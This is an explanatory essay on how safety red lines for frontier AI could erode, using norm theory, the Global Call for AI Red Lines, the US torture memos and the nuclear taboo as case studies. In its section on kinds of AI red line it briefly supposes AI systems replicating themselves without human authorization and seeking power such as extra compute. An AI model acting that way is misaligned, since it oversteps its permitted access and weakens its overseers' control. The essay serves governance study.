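# How safety red lines for frontier AI could erode through incremental normalization

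## What AI red lines are and how a norm can weaken

AI red lines are limits, declared in advance, that an AI system, its developer or its user must not cross. Governments have declared a few, companies have written others into their own policies, and campaigners have proposed many more. Typical candidates are bans on giving an AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons and on building a model that can copy itself to other computers without permission. Most of these limits are only a few years old, so there is little evidence yet of how well they last. The prohibitions on torture, chemical weapons and the use of nuclear weapons have a much longer record, and the political scientists who study them have developed most of the vocabulary for describing how a prohibition takes hold and how it fails.

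Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, give the usual definition of a norm: a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". The identity matters because a doctor who repeats a patient's secret breaks a professional norm that does not apply to a neighbour who does the same. A norm differs from a habit in that people object when someone departs from it. They object when someone walks to the front of a queue, for example, but not when a colleague stops taking tea at four.

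A taboo is a norm so strong that people do not even consider breaking it. A hungry passenger on a stranded train might think about taking a sandwich from an unattended trolley and decide against it, but would not think of eating another passenger.

A red line has a stated limit, which many norms lack. For example, a parent draws a red line by telling a new driver that they will lose the car keys if they have even one drink before driving. The rule is a red line whether or not the teenager or anyone else thinks it is right, so a red line can exist before any norm supports it.

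Incremental normalization is a process in which small departures from a limit become accepted one by one, until the limit no longer constrains behaviour. Suppose a road has a limit of 50 kilometres an hour, and drivers find that the police ignore 54. Soon most traffic moves at 54, newcomers learn that this speed is normal, and 58 looks like a small excess. Years later the sign still reads 50, and nobody has argued for raising the limit. If the habit persists, the result is norm erosion, a lasting loss of the norm's power to guide what people do.

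### How a norm forms

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into emergence, cascade and internalization. During emergence, people they call norm entrepreneurs try to persuade states to accept a new standard, which usually competes with an older one. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the Red Cross. He and his colleagues then had to persuade military commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war. Such persuasion can take a long time. Campaigners for women's suffrage needed more than eighty years, from the Seneca Falls meeting of 1848 until 1930, to persuade twenty states.

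Adoption then sped up, and in the twenty years after 1930 some forty-eight more countries gave women the vote, even where no domestic movement was pressing for it. Finnemore and Sikkink call this a cascade, in which states adopt a norm because other states have, out of a wish for legitimacy, conformity with their peers and esteem. The tipping point rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted the norm, though it also matters which states they are. A ban on landmines, for example, needs the support of the countries that make them. Sixty states supported a ban by May 1997. France and Britain, both producers, joined them in the middle of that year, and by December 124 states supported it, though the United States stayed out.

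Once a norm is internalized, people comply almost automatically and stop arguing about it, as with women's right to vote or the protection of medics in war, which few people still debate.

A norm may never reach a tipping point. Temperance did not, although many of its campaigners also campaigned against slavery and for suffrage. Two of the explanations that Finnemore and Sikkink collect for why some norms succeed bear on AI. Clear and specific norms seem to do better than complex ones, and so do norms against bodily harm to innocent people, especially where the chain from cause to victim is short. That chain is short for a landmine but much longer for a published AI model that helps a stranger build a weapon two years later.

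Later scholars have objected mostly to the final stage, in which the norm becomes permanent. García Iommi (2019), in *Norm internalisation revisited*, argues that people still dispute internalized norms, and she adds a fourth stage, regression, in which a norm becomes obsolete, changes or is replaced by another. She also drops the assumption that compliance is nearly automatic. In her account, a norm can be fully internalized, meaning that everyone concerned recognizes it as valid, even if some of them break it.

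Norms can also change without anyone campaigning against them. Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss made this argument about autonomous weapons in 2018. According to the summary in *Norms*, an encyclopedia entry by Dal Mastio and Panizza (2026), militaries develop, test and deploy the systems, and this practice comes to define what counts as appropriate, even where it contradicts more basic commitments. Of the ideas in norm theory, this one is closest to the example of the drivers on the 50-kilometre road.

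### Telling a weakened norm from a broken one

If norms can decay quietly, an observer needs some way of noticing. Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann proposed four measures of a norm's robustness in 2019, which Dal Mastio and Panizza also set out:

- Concordance: do the actors concerned still endorse the norm, in treaties and in what they say?
- Compliance: do they follow it?
- Third-party reactions: when someone breaks it, do others object or impose sanctions?
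- Implementation: have institutions built it into their laws, rules and procedures?

A single violation counts against compliance with a norm, but it is only one case among many. People commit murder every day, and no one concludes that the norm against murder has eroded. The responses to a violation are more informative. If other actors protest, the norm is working, since disapproval is the main sign that a norm exists. The violator's excuses are also evidence, because a driver who excuses his speeding by saying that his wife is in labour accepts that the speed limit applies to him. Finnemore and Sikkink point to the American explanations of why the United States had to keep landmines in South Korea, which no government would have bothered to give without a norm against mines.

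Signs that a norm is eroding include repeated violations, fewer protests, excuses that get shorter and eventually stop, and changes to the written rules. No single sign is proof, and *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) observes that scholars who favour different measures can reach opposite conclusions about the same norm. A prohibition with universal treaty membership and poor compliance is strong if judged by membership but weak if judged by compliance. Conduct also has to be compared with the original limit, because comparing each year only with the one before will show only small changes.

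The kind of dispute people have over a norm matters as much as how often they break it. *Contestation from within* (Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff, 2024) distinguishes two kinds. In applicatory contestation, the parties accept the norm but disagree about whether it covers a case or what it requires there. In validity contestation, somebody denies that the norm should govern such cases at all. *Unlocking the Agency of the Governed* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and Lesch, 2017) illustrates the difference with cheap generic copies of patented AIDS drugs. A government that says patents should not apply to medicines is contesting validity. Most of the actual challengers made an applicatory argument. They accepted patent rules as legitimate but said the rules should allow wider exemptions in a health emergency, and they got the interpretation changed.

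Validity contestation is the more dangerous kind, at least when it spreads among those the norm is supposed to bind. Even then, an open attack can sometimes strengthen the norm by provoking many others to defend it. Applicatory contestation often helps a norm because it forces people to say what the rule means in a new situation and what would count as breaking it. Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023), in *International Norm Disputes*, found that norms stay robust under such disputes as long as they do not become permanent.

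That proviso matters a great deal for incremental normalization, where each step tends to arrive as a question of application, such as whether driving at 54 is really speeding. Lesch and colleagues warn that such arguments can conceal a deeper challenge to a norm, or may be intended to weaken it gradually while everyone still professes it. A dispute over how to apply a norm can also become a dispute over the norm itself. After the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Sudan's sitting president, Omar al-Bashir, in 2009, African objections hardened and spread until several states were questioning the court's authority. Lesch and colleagues put much of the blame on the court and the UN Security Council, which did not respond to the criticism. If they are right, whether a disputed norm survives depends partly on whether its critics get a hearing.

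### Three kinds of AI red line

Norms bind actors, and with AI it is not always obvious who the actor is. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy blog, separates limits on how people use AI from limits on how AI systems behave. It helps to treat limits on what a developer does with a model as a third group. The campaign behind the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which began in September 2025, gives an example of each.

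| What the line limits | Example | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| What a model can do | No AI system capable of replicating itself without explicit human authorization | The developer, who must show that the model stays within the limit |
| What a developer does | No uncontrolled release of cyber-attack agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure | The company or laboratory that trains and releases the model |
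| What a user does | No handing of nuclear launch authority to an AI system | Governments and their armed forces |

A limit on a model's abilities still binds people, since nobody can shame or sanction software. The evidence that a model has crossed a capability line is a test result above some value, rather than an act by a user, and it may appear before any harm has occurred. The people running the test are often the people who want to release the model. These conditions leave much room for applicatory contestation, meaning disputes over whether a norm applies to a particular case.

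Precise wording leaves less room to reinterpret a red line. The OECD blog essay recommends defining one boundary for clearly acceptable behaviour and another for clearly unacceptable behaviour, then using case studies to shrink the grey area between them. This works fairly well for self-replication, which involves identifiable actions, but not for "power-seeking", because some definitions include an AI system that requests more computing power to finish a harmless task. The essay also says developers should have to prove in advance that their systems will stay within the line, as operators of nuclear plants must, but acknowledges that they probably can't do this for current language models. Companies have also drawn their own lines in safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie dangerous capabilities to required safeguards.

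### The Global Call and what governments have agreed

Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the Global Call. They launched it on 22 September 2025, during the 80th session of the UN General Assembly, with the support of more than 200 prominent individuals and 50 organizations. By July 2026, it had the support of more than 300 individuals and 90 organizations. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once ran the international body that oversees the chemical weapons ban. Signatories from the AI industry include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton; and the Chinese developer Z.ai.

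They urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make those lines "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". They did not specify the lines, and the campaign lists examples without endorsing any, leaving the definitions to scientists and diplomats. The route the campaign suggested was more modest than the agreement it demanded. By the deadline, the General Assembly might take up a resolution welcoming red lines and inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states might open talks on a treaty.

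Leaving the red lines undefined made signing easier but postponed the work of defining them. In December 2025 The Future Society brought 76 experts from 16 countries together in London to work on definitions. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, its account of the meeting, lists seven areas of concern, from weapons of mass destruction to the manipulation of children, and notes that participants did not fully agree on the specific red lines. On self-improving AI, participants pointed out that AI systems already help to build their successors, so any threshold will look arbitrary. Even before there was a rule, they expected governments and companies to plead national security and to claim that superficial human oversight satisfies it. This would be the corrosive kind of applicatory contestation. The campaign has since reported that the same six areas of risk came up independently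 at every workshop it held. That is some evidence of shared concern, but the campaign convened the workshops, and people can agree that an area is dangerous while still being far from agreeing where to draw the line.

Governments had accepted some limits before the campaign began. In 2021, all 193 member states of UNESCO adopted a recommendation that calls for prohibiting social scoring and mass surveillance by AI. In 2024, the American and Chinese heads of state agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. At a summit in Seoul that year, 27 countries and the European Union committed to identifying risk thresholds that frontier AI systems must not cross without effective mitigation. The Seoul text leaves the thresholds to be set later, and they are conditional from the start because systems may cross them if the risks are effectively mitigated. A few binding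 laws also exist, notably the European Union's AI Act and a Council of Europe convention.

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance was the obvious place to go further. The General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025, and it first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, with more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. IISD, a sustainable development institute, reported that Secretary-General António Guterres named red lines as one of his four priorities, alongside safety, capacity and transparency. Civil society groups asked the co-chairs to include prohibitions in their summary, among them bans on social scoring and on AI that enhances chemical, biological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*.

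UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas of emerging convergence that the co-chairs found: the promise of AI for development, the gap between countries in computing power and skills, the protection of human rights and of children, and the need for cooperation. Red lines are not among them. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists the next session for 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, which is four months after the campaign's deadline.

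Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the need for guardrails on AI at their 2026 summit, according to the organizers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, who report no new limit resulting from the discussion. As of early December 2026, the general agreement that the Global Call's signatories wanted does not appear to exist.

On Finnemore and Sikkink's scheme, most AI red lines are still emerging. Counting the states that support a norm can be misleading here. UNESCO's recommendation has the support of far more than a third of the world's governments, which is high concordance, but it doesn't oblige any of them to implement anything. A norm that never reaches its tipping point has not eroded, because it never had the power to guide behaviour. Anyone claiming that an AI red line has eroded therefore has to show that it once held somebody back.

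## How redefinition and claimed exceptions strained the torture prohibition

Kutz (2014) judges in *How Norms Die* that the prohibition of torture restrained American interrogators for at least fifteen years before the attacks of 11 September 2001. They expected prosecution if they broke it, and many took professional pride in getting answers without force. They also believed that torture by Americans would put captured Americans at risk. Yet within a year of the attacks, government lawyers had approved waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a bound prisoner's covered face until he feels he is drowning. The lawyers did this without repealing any law, by narrowing the meaning of "torture" and claiming that the president could override the ban in wartime.

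### An absolute ban with an unclear threshold

After the Second World War, governments wrote the ban on torture into one treaty after another. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 protected prisoners in war, and the European Convention on Human Rights followed in 1950. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966 made the ban one of the few obligations that a state may not suspend even in an emergency. Under the UN Convention against Torture of 1984, no government may use war, political instability or any other public emergency to justify torture, and each must prosecute its own torturers. The United States helped to draft the Convention, ratified it in 1994 and made torture a federal crime. In 1999 it told the UN that no exceptional circumstances could justify torture.

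None of this settled how bad treatment had to be before it counted as torture. Lesch (2023), in *From Norm Violations to Norm Development*, traces much of the uncertainty to two European cases. In 1967 Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought a complaint against the military junta that had just seized power in Greece. The European Commission of Human Rights, which examined cases before they could reach the European Court, found that the Greek authorities used electric shocks and beatings on the soles of the feet. It had no legal definition of torture to apply, so in 1969 it wrote one. Inhuman treatment meant deliberately causing severe suffering that was "unjustifiable" in the particular situation. Torture was inhuman treatment with a purpose, such as getting a confession, and was "generally an aggravated form" of it. A reader could take "unjustifiable" to mean that some situations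 might justify such treatment, and "generally an aggravated form" left open how much worse torture had to be.

The other case came from Northern Ireland, where in 1971 British forces made detainees stand against walls, hooded them, subjected them to white noise and deprived them of sleep and food. Ireland complained, and in 1976 the Commission found that these "five techniques" were torture. Two years later the European Court disagreed. It held that the techniques were inhuman and therefore violated the European Convention, but that they were not torture, because torture carried a "special stigma" that belonged only to "very serious and cruel suffering".

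The drafters of the 1984 Convention had to choose between these readings. Britain, with American support, pressed for language that matched the Court's 1978 ruling. The drafters left out "aggravated" and defined torture as severe pain or suffering, physical or mental, that an official intentionally inflicts or permits for a purpose such as obtaining information. However, they put torture and lesser ill-treatment in separate articles and attached the clause ruling out exceptions only to torture. A government therefore benefited if its methods counted as lesser ill-treatment. An Israeli commission cited the 1978 ruling in 1987 to support "moderate physical pressure" during interrogations, and American lawyers cited it in 2002.

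### The American memos, step by step

The paper trail in *But we don't call it 'torture'!* (Birdsall, 2016) begins in January 2002 with the question of whom the law protected. Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, argued in a draft memo to President George W. Bush that a new kind of war "renders obsolete" the Geneva Conventions' limits on questioning enemy prisoners. The administration then denied the Conventions' protection to prisoners at its base in Guantánamo Bay, Cuba.

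The lawyers then narrowed the definition of torture. On 1 August 2002 Jay Bybee, who headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, answered Gonzales's request for advice on interrogation with a memo. American law, like the Convention, defined torture as causing "severe" pain. Bybee took this to mean pain like that of "organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death", and he said mental harm had to last for months or years. He also argued that even if a method did amount to torture, a law that stopped the president from ordering it in a military campaign would be unconstitutional.

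In a companion memo to John Rizzo, the CIA's acting general counsel, Bybee applied his definition to a list of methods. According to Kutz, two contract psychologists, James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, had developed the methods by reversing a programme that taught American soldiers how to resist torture. Bybee approved all of them. He accepted that waterboarding amounted to a threat of imminent death, which his definition covered. But he reasoned that without prolonged mental harm, it caused no severe mental suffering and so was not torture.

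In March 2003 John Yoo, a lawyer in Bybee's office, wrote to the Pentagon's general counsel and widened the exception. He argued that if the president ordered methods the Convention forbade, the order would suspend that part of the treaty. The Convention also rules out necessity as a justification, but Congress had not copied that clause into the criminal statute, so Yoo concluded that an interrogator on trial could plead necessity.

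Meanwhile the methods spread. CIA officers used them on "high-value" prisoners in Afghanistan and Poland. The Defense Department adopted them at Guantánamo, and military intelligence officers who transferred from there brought them to Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. Kutz estimates that hundreds of detainees were abused between 2002 and 2007, though interrogators waterboarded only a handful. When the abuse came to light, officials blamed a few "bad apples". A Senate inquiry rejected that explanation in 2008, finding that senior officials had asked how to use aggressive techniques, redefined the law to make them look legal, and authorized them.

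Photographs from Abu Ghraib became public in the spring of 2004, and the first Bybee memo leaked that June. The Justice Department soon disowned it. Later that year Daniel Levin, then acting head of Bybee's old office, signed a replacement in which he called torture "abhorrent" and returned to a definition closer to the Convention's. He dropped the section on presidential power as unnecessary, without saying that it was wrong. He also placed no new limits on the techniques in the second memo, so the CIA could still waterboard detainees.

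In 2005, the Senate voted 90 to 9 for a measure by the Republican senator John McCain that became the Detainee Treatment Act. It restricted military interrogators to the methods in the Army Field Manual and barred all American officials from cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of prisoners anywhere in the world. Bush signed it and stated that he would interpret it in line with his powers as commander in chief. The Act also protected officials from prosecution for what they had already done, which *Breaking the Ban?* (Schmidt and Sikkink, 2019) describes as retroactive immunity.

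Some officials objected internally. In February 2006 Philip Zelikow, an adviser to the secretary of state, wrote that several of the techniques were cruel, inhuman or degrading under the Convention, and the White House tried to collect and destroy every copy of his memo. That year the Supreme Court ruled that the minimum protections of the Geneva Conventions applied to the conflict with al-Qaeda. In July 2007 Steven Bradbury of the Office of Legal Counsel approved six methods for the CIA, down from ten in a 2005 memo, and left out waterboarding. He no longer argued much about what "torture" meant. Instead, he wrote that treatment was illegally cruel only if it would "shock the conscience", which depended partly on what the government stood to gain from it, although the original rule allowed no such weighing.

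Torture and other cruelty went on in secret prisons until late 2007, three years after the Justice Department withdrew the first memo. President Barack Obama ordered every agency to follow the Army Field Manual on 22 January 2009, two days after taking office, and Congress made that requirement law in 2015. But Obama ruled out prosecuting interrogators who had relied on the memos. Justice Department investigators found that Bybee and Yoo had committed professional misconduct, but a more senior official reduced the finding to "poor judgment".

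Birdsall describes how the government's excuses changed as more facts came out. Officials first denied that systematic torture had happened, then said that "enhanced interrogation" was not torture, and finally said that it had been necessary. With each excuse, they conceded that torture is normally wrong, a sign that the norm still had force. The last excuse was still worse than the others, because officials were claiming an exception to a norm that allows none.

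### Had the norm died?

Some scholars thought the torture prohibition was dying, at least in the United States. In *Norm regress* (2007), a thesis he developed into a 2009 article, McKeown called key members of the Bush administration "norm revisionists" because they were trying to change what the norm required of their country, not just breaking it. He argued that they had succeeded in normalizing torture at home, a process he called norm regress. He warned that if liberal states tortured again, the international norm could also face a crisis of legitimacy.

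The political scientist Charli Carpenter objected on the blog Duck of Minerva in 2012 that McKeown relied too heavily on the apathy of the American public, when the reactions of other states were the better test of an international norm. She also questioned his assumption that a norm weakens when a country with moral authority breaks it. The country might lose its authority instead, with little or no damage to the norm.

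Kutz argues that a strong norm starts to die when officials discuss an option they would once have excluded without a thought. They then weigh the norm, which they had treated as categorical, against other aims. Later they mention it mainly as an obstacle to avoid, and eventually they don't mention it at all. Kutz blames a "utilitarianism of fear" for the American case. Policymakers began to compare all options by the lives they might save, and if the feared attack was catastrophic enough, even a very small chance of it could justify anything.

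The memos fit this account well, except for its last stage. Yoo clearly treated the norm as an obstacle when he searched for a gap in the criminal statute. But officials never stopped invoking the norm in public, and in June 2004 Bush said that torture "is wrong no matter where it occurs". Kutz himself accepts that Obama may have revived the norm.

His other case, the American norm against assassination, eroded further. In 2001 the US ambassador to Israel condemned Israel's targeted killings as extrajudicial, and a poll that August found that 68% of Americans disapproved of them. By 2014 the United States had carried out more than a thousand drone strikes, and 66% of American voters supported the policy. Part of that change may reflect that the first poll asked about Israeli strikes and the second about American ones. Still, Kutz concludes that among policymakers a broad prohibition had become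 a broad permission. The ban rested on a presidential order rather than criminal law, and its legal boundaries were easier to stretch. The drone programme also met little open resistance from the military, whereas some officers had fought the torture policy.

American opinion also shifted toward accepting torture. In November 2001, two months after the attacks, 66% of those polled could not imagine a scenario in which they would support torturing terrorism suspects. From 2004 onwards, according to the surveys that Kutz collects, no more than 32% said they always opposed it, and by 2011, 53% supported occasional or routine torture of suspects. Pollsters worded the questions differently, so the exact size of the shift is uncertain, but it is large and hard to reconcile with Birdsall's statement that the administration's position had very little public support. Most of the change seems to have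 come after the government's conduct became public knowledge.

### What happened in other countries

Schmidt and Sikkink supply the international evidence that Carpenter had found missing. They also disagree with Birdsall, who argues that in the memos the administration disputed only the norm's meaning and application, not its validity. Schmidt and Sikkink reply that the norm includes a ban on exceptions, so anyone who claims an exception is denying the norm. They call this covert validity contestation because officials publicly insisted that they were obeying the law. Their reading seems better for the claims about presidential power. Bybee's definition is closer to an ordinary dispute over application, although he defined torture so narrowly that the ban would cover very little.

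To see whether this weakened the norm elsewhere, they compared the periods before and after 2001 on endorsement, outside reactions, compliance and implementation.

States continued to endorse the prohibition. None withdrew from the Convention or from the two regional treaties against torture, and more than forty ratified the Convention after 2000, bringing the total to 162 by 2017. Ten of these new parties refused to recognize the authority of the Convention's monitoring committee, a small warning sign. But 26 states formally objected to reservations that seemed to undermine the treaty; such objections had been rare before 2000.

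Evidence of outside reactions comes from 251,287 American diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks published in 2010 and 2011. The cables record what officials said in private, but they include nothing classified as top secret and cover some countries much better than others. European governments objected, but slowly. Dutch officials raised the treatment of detainees at every bilateral discussion of human rights from August 2002 to August 2003, with little effect, and the European Union issued no public statement until December 2006. Some practical responses were stronger. Worry about what would happen to captured fighters delayed the deployment of Dutch troops to Afghanistan by nearly two and a half years. Britain, Canada, Denmark and the Netherlands made agreements with the Afghan government that let them check on prisoners they handed over.

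Other governments borrowed the American vocabulary. An EU official reported in 2004 that Sudan was using the idea of "illegal combatants" to justify its actions, and in 2014 the authorities in Comoros called their own treatment of detainees "enhanced interrogation techniques". Even so, researchers found no state that applauded torture or declared the norm dead. China, Iran and Syria accused the United States of hypocrisy, which makes sense only if the norm is valid.

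Schmidt and Sikkink found that compliance with the torture prohibition had suffered. They used yearly torture scores for 202 countries from a human rights dataset whose coders rate each country from 0 to 2, based on reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department. The world average rose mostly in the 1980s and stayed roughly flat after 2000. They then compared forty states that had helped the CIA, by assisting in kidnappings, hosting secret prisons or torturing prisoners on its behalf, with all other states. Before 2001, average torture scores did not differ significantly between the two groups. Afterwards, scores in the states that had helped the CIA rose relative to the rest.

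Helping the CIA may merely have drawn attention to abuses that were already happening. The paper argues that this is unlikely, because investigators concentrated on Europe while nearly all of the jump in 2006 and 2007 came from countries outside it, such as Algeria, Jordan and Malaysia. It suggests that governments took cooperation as permission to commit abuses. When an American official challenged the Gambia over detentions and torture in 2006, the speaker of its parliament replied that "the world is different since 9/11" and pointed to Guantánamo. The comparison cannot prove that cooperation caused the increase, since governments that agreed to help may have differed in ways the earlier scores did not capture.

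Implementation of the prohibition kept advancing. The number of states with a standing invitation to UN human rights investigators rose from 32 in 2001 to 94 in 2011. By then, 61 states had also ratified a protocol to the Convention that requires national bodies to monitor compliance.

### Whether the dispute made the ban clearer

Birdsall argues that the rejection of the memos clarified the ban and arguably strengthened it. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Lesch's account of the UN Committee against Torture, which monitors the Convention. The committee told Israel in 1997 that moderate physical pressure was torture, and in 2006 it told the United States to stop using waterboarding and several other methods. In 2008 it generalized these decisions, stating that terrorism justifies no exception and that the Convention applies wherever a state has effective control, including in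 secret prisons abroad. It also stated that the ban on lesser ill-treatment is as absolute as the ban on torture, which means a lawyer gains much less by arguing that a method is merely cruel.

The UN General Assembly endorsed the statement that year. The US State Department disputed that it had any legal effect, but human rights courts have cited it since. In 2007, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had refused to accept Bybee's pain threshold as customary law, regardless of how powerful the country proposing it was.

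The improvement came late for the prisoners, because the American programme ran for about five years after the first memo. Stimmer's *Norm Clarification* (2025) finds that the dispute weakened the norm while it lasted. The clarification may also not be permanent. In *American Torture from the Philippines to Iraq*, d'Ambruoso argues that the vague boundary of torture invites redefinition. Nobody can say how many hours of forced standing amount to torture, so an official who wants to use the method can always claim to have stopped short. He adds that the ban encourages some people to think torture works, because they assume that breaking the rules brings an advantage. He found much the same justifications in the Philippine-American War of 1899–1902, in Vietnam and after 2001, so the European rulings cannot be the whole explanation.

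Schmidt and Sikkink, by contrast, list the norm's precision among the reasons it survived. Both claims can be true, because the ban is very precise about exceptions but vague about how severe treatment must be to count as torture. The Army Field Manual partly avoids this problem by listing what interrogators may do, so they don't have to work out where cruelty becomes torture. Any prohibition, including those AI companies have written for themselves, is weaker if someone can reword its threshold as they approach it.

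### Why the damage stayed mostly local

Formal commitment to the prohibition has kept growing, and the Convention had 174 parties by 2025. Practice still falls far short of it, as it did before 2001. Amnesty International reported torture in 141 countries in 2014. Schmidt and Sikkink's scores end in 2011, so they cannot rule out a later decline. In the United States, Donald Trump campaigned in 2016 on bringing back methods worse than waterboarding. His administration had not done so by early 2019, which Schmidt and Sikkink largely credit to resistance from the military and the foreign policy establishment.

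American power did not spread the new definition of torture abroad. On Schmidt and Sikkink's evidence, the countries where the norm weakened differed from those where it held partly in whether they had helped the CIA and partly in whether their officials expected to be held accountable. Irish officials worried in 2004 that Ireland might breach the Convention if a plane carrying prisoners stopped at Shannon airport. Britain began requiring formal requests for American intelligence flights for similar reasons. Even among the forty states that helped the CIA, the democracies showed no worsening in human rights practices afterwards. Accountability and democracy tend to go together, so it is hard to say how much of this was due to the courts alone.

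The United States was also a democracy with strong courts, but the memos had weakened the expectation of punishment. Because torture is a crime of intent under American law, an interrogator who relied on official legal advice could say he had acted in good faith. Kutz thinks the lawyers wrote the memos largely to provide that defence. The defence could not protect anyone from foreign courts. In November 2009 an Italian court convicted 23 Americans, in their absence, and two Italians of kidnapping a terrorism suspect in Milan and sending him to Egypt, where interrogators tortured him. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled against Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Lithuania and Italy for their parts in the programme.

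## How the nuclear taboo formed and whether it is wearing down

American lawyers could narrow the ban on torture because nobody can say exactly how much suffering counts as torture. The prohibition on using nuclear weapons leaves less room for argument because it is clear whether a government has exploded one in war. None has since August 1945. The prohibition is weaker in law, however. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that using nuclear weapons would "generally" be unlawful, but it could not decide whether this held for a state fighting for its survival. The United States has consistently voted against UN resolutions that declare their use illegal.

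Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, calls this prohibition a taboo on first use. She means the belief that using nuclear weapons would be wrong, which is distinct from the fact that nobody has used them since 1945. The belief developed after the bomb was built, and the American government spent much of the 1950s trying to stop it from taking hold.

### How the bomb became a separate kind of weapon

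In 1945 about 86% of Americans approved of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The US Air Force saw the bomb as an addition to ordinary strategic bombing and planned to drop it on enemy cities in the next war. But poison gas set a different precedent, because armies had used it in the First World War and mostly left it alone in the Second. When reports of radiation deaths came out of Japan, the War Department tried to play them down, apparently because radiation made the bomb look like a kind of poison.

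President Harry Truman helped to set the bomb apart from other weapons. The day after Nagasaki he halted further atomic attacks, telling his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was "too horrible". In 1946 he gave custody of the weapons to a civilian commission and let only the president decide whether to use them. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly, in its first resolution, called for eliminating atomic weapons and others "adaptable to mass destruction". In 1948 a UN commission defined weapons of mass destruction to include atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, so even a small atomic bomb counted as one.

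Some of the diplomacy was self-interested. The Soviet Union relied on a large army and had reason to discredit the weapon on which the United States depended. It regularly proposed a ban on nuclear weapons, and in 1950 the communist-led World Peace Council started a petition that 500 million people signed. American officials dismissed these efforts as propaganda. Tannenwald thinks that dismissal would have been more successful if Western protesters and developing countries had not been asking for much the same thing.

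Mass protest began after the American hydrogen bomb test of 1954. Fallout from testing was spreading around the world, and scientists had already found radioactive strontium in animal bones and milk products. Campaigners taught people to see the bomb as a poison as well as an explosive. By the mid-1950s, most Americans told pollsters they opposed using nuclear weapons first.

President Dwight Eisenhower's administration, by contrast, deliberately tried to normalize nuclear weapons, an effort that depended on making them smaller. In October 1953 it adopted a policy of treating nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". That month Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the National Security Council that "we must manage to remove the taboo". The armed services built small battlefield weapons into their plans, and from December 1954 NATO commanders could plan to use them promptly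 even if the enemy had not. In public, Dulles attacked the "false distinction" between nuclear and conventional arms, and in 1957 he argued that new designs could confine the damage to chosen targets.

The Eisenhower administration's effort to have nuclear weapons treated as conventional ones failed. In May 1957 Dulles told his colleagues that world opinion was not ready for nuclear weapons in local wars, and that if the United States used them it would look like "a ruthless military power, as was Germany earlier". He still expected opinion to change. Neither he nor Eisenhower shared the taboo, but their belief that other people did helped keep them from using nuclear weapons in Korea, Indochina and the Taiwan Strait. Each crisis that passed without a nuclear strike made a strike harder to justify in the next one.

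Later American leaders wrote some of this restraint into agreements. The United States accepted its first legal limit on nuclear use in 1967, when it joined an arrangement that made Latin America a nuclear-free zone. In 1978 it promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Robert McNamara and Dean Rusk, who ran the Defense and State Departments for most of the 1960s, quietly opposed first use. Rusk later wrote that first use would have left Americans wearing "the mark of Cain" for generations. President Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger discussed a nuclear strike on North Vietnam but knew that other people's beliefs ruled it out.

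Tannenwald does not think the taboo was inevitable. She writes that if Eisenhower had been president before Truman, it might have developed quite differently or not at all.

### Why the line falls at any use

Dulles was drawing on an old military argument that whether a weapon is good or bad depends on its use. By that standard, a small nuclear weapon fired at a warship far out at sea could be more humane than a conventional raid on a city. The firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 killed 80,000 to 100,000 people, at least as many as died immediately at Hiroshima. A ban on any nuclear use therefore does not track harm very closely.

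The main argument for drawing the line at no nuclear use is the risk of escalation. President John F. Kennedy said in 1962 that "once one resorts to nuclear weapons one moves into a whole new world", because nobody could then prevent further escalation. If the nuclear powers had agreed to use only small warheads, each side in a war would have had to judge whether the other's last explosion was within the limit, and a slightly larger reply would have looked like a minor adjustment. A limit of zero is much easier to check, which also makes it an obvious one for enemies to settle on. But it was not obvious in 1953, when the United States, the world's strongest military power, was promoting a different line.

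American officials later gave up useful technologies to protect the taboo. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted to use nuclear explosions for industrial purposes, but the government abandoned the programme in 1974. Cost and pollution were among the reasons, but the strategist Thomas Schelling thought the decisive argument was that such explosions would get the world used to nuclear explosions in general. A few years later, protests led President Jimmy Carter to shelve the neutron bomb, which produced less blast and more radiation than other warheads. It was hardly more inhumane than the weapons already in the arsenal, but opponents feared that it would make nuclear war seem more acceptable. In both cases, people rejected a fairly harmless step because of the steps that might follow, and a limit has to work this way to survive incremental normalization.

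### Deterrence, prudence or luck

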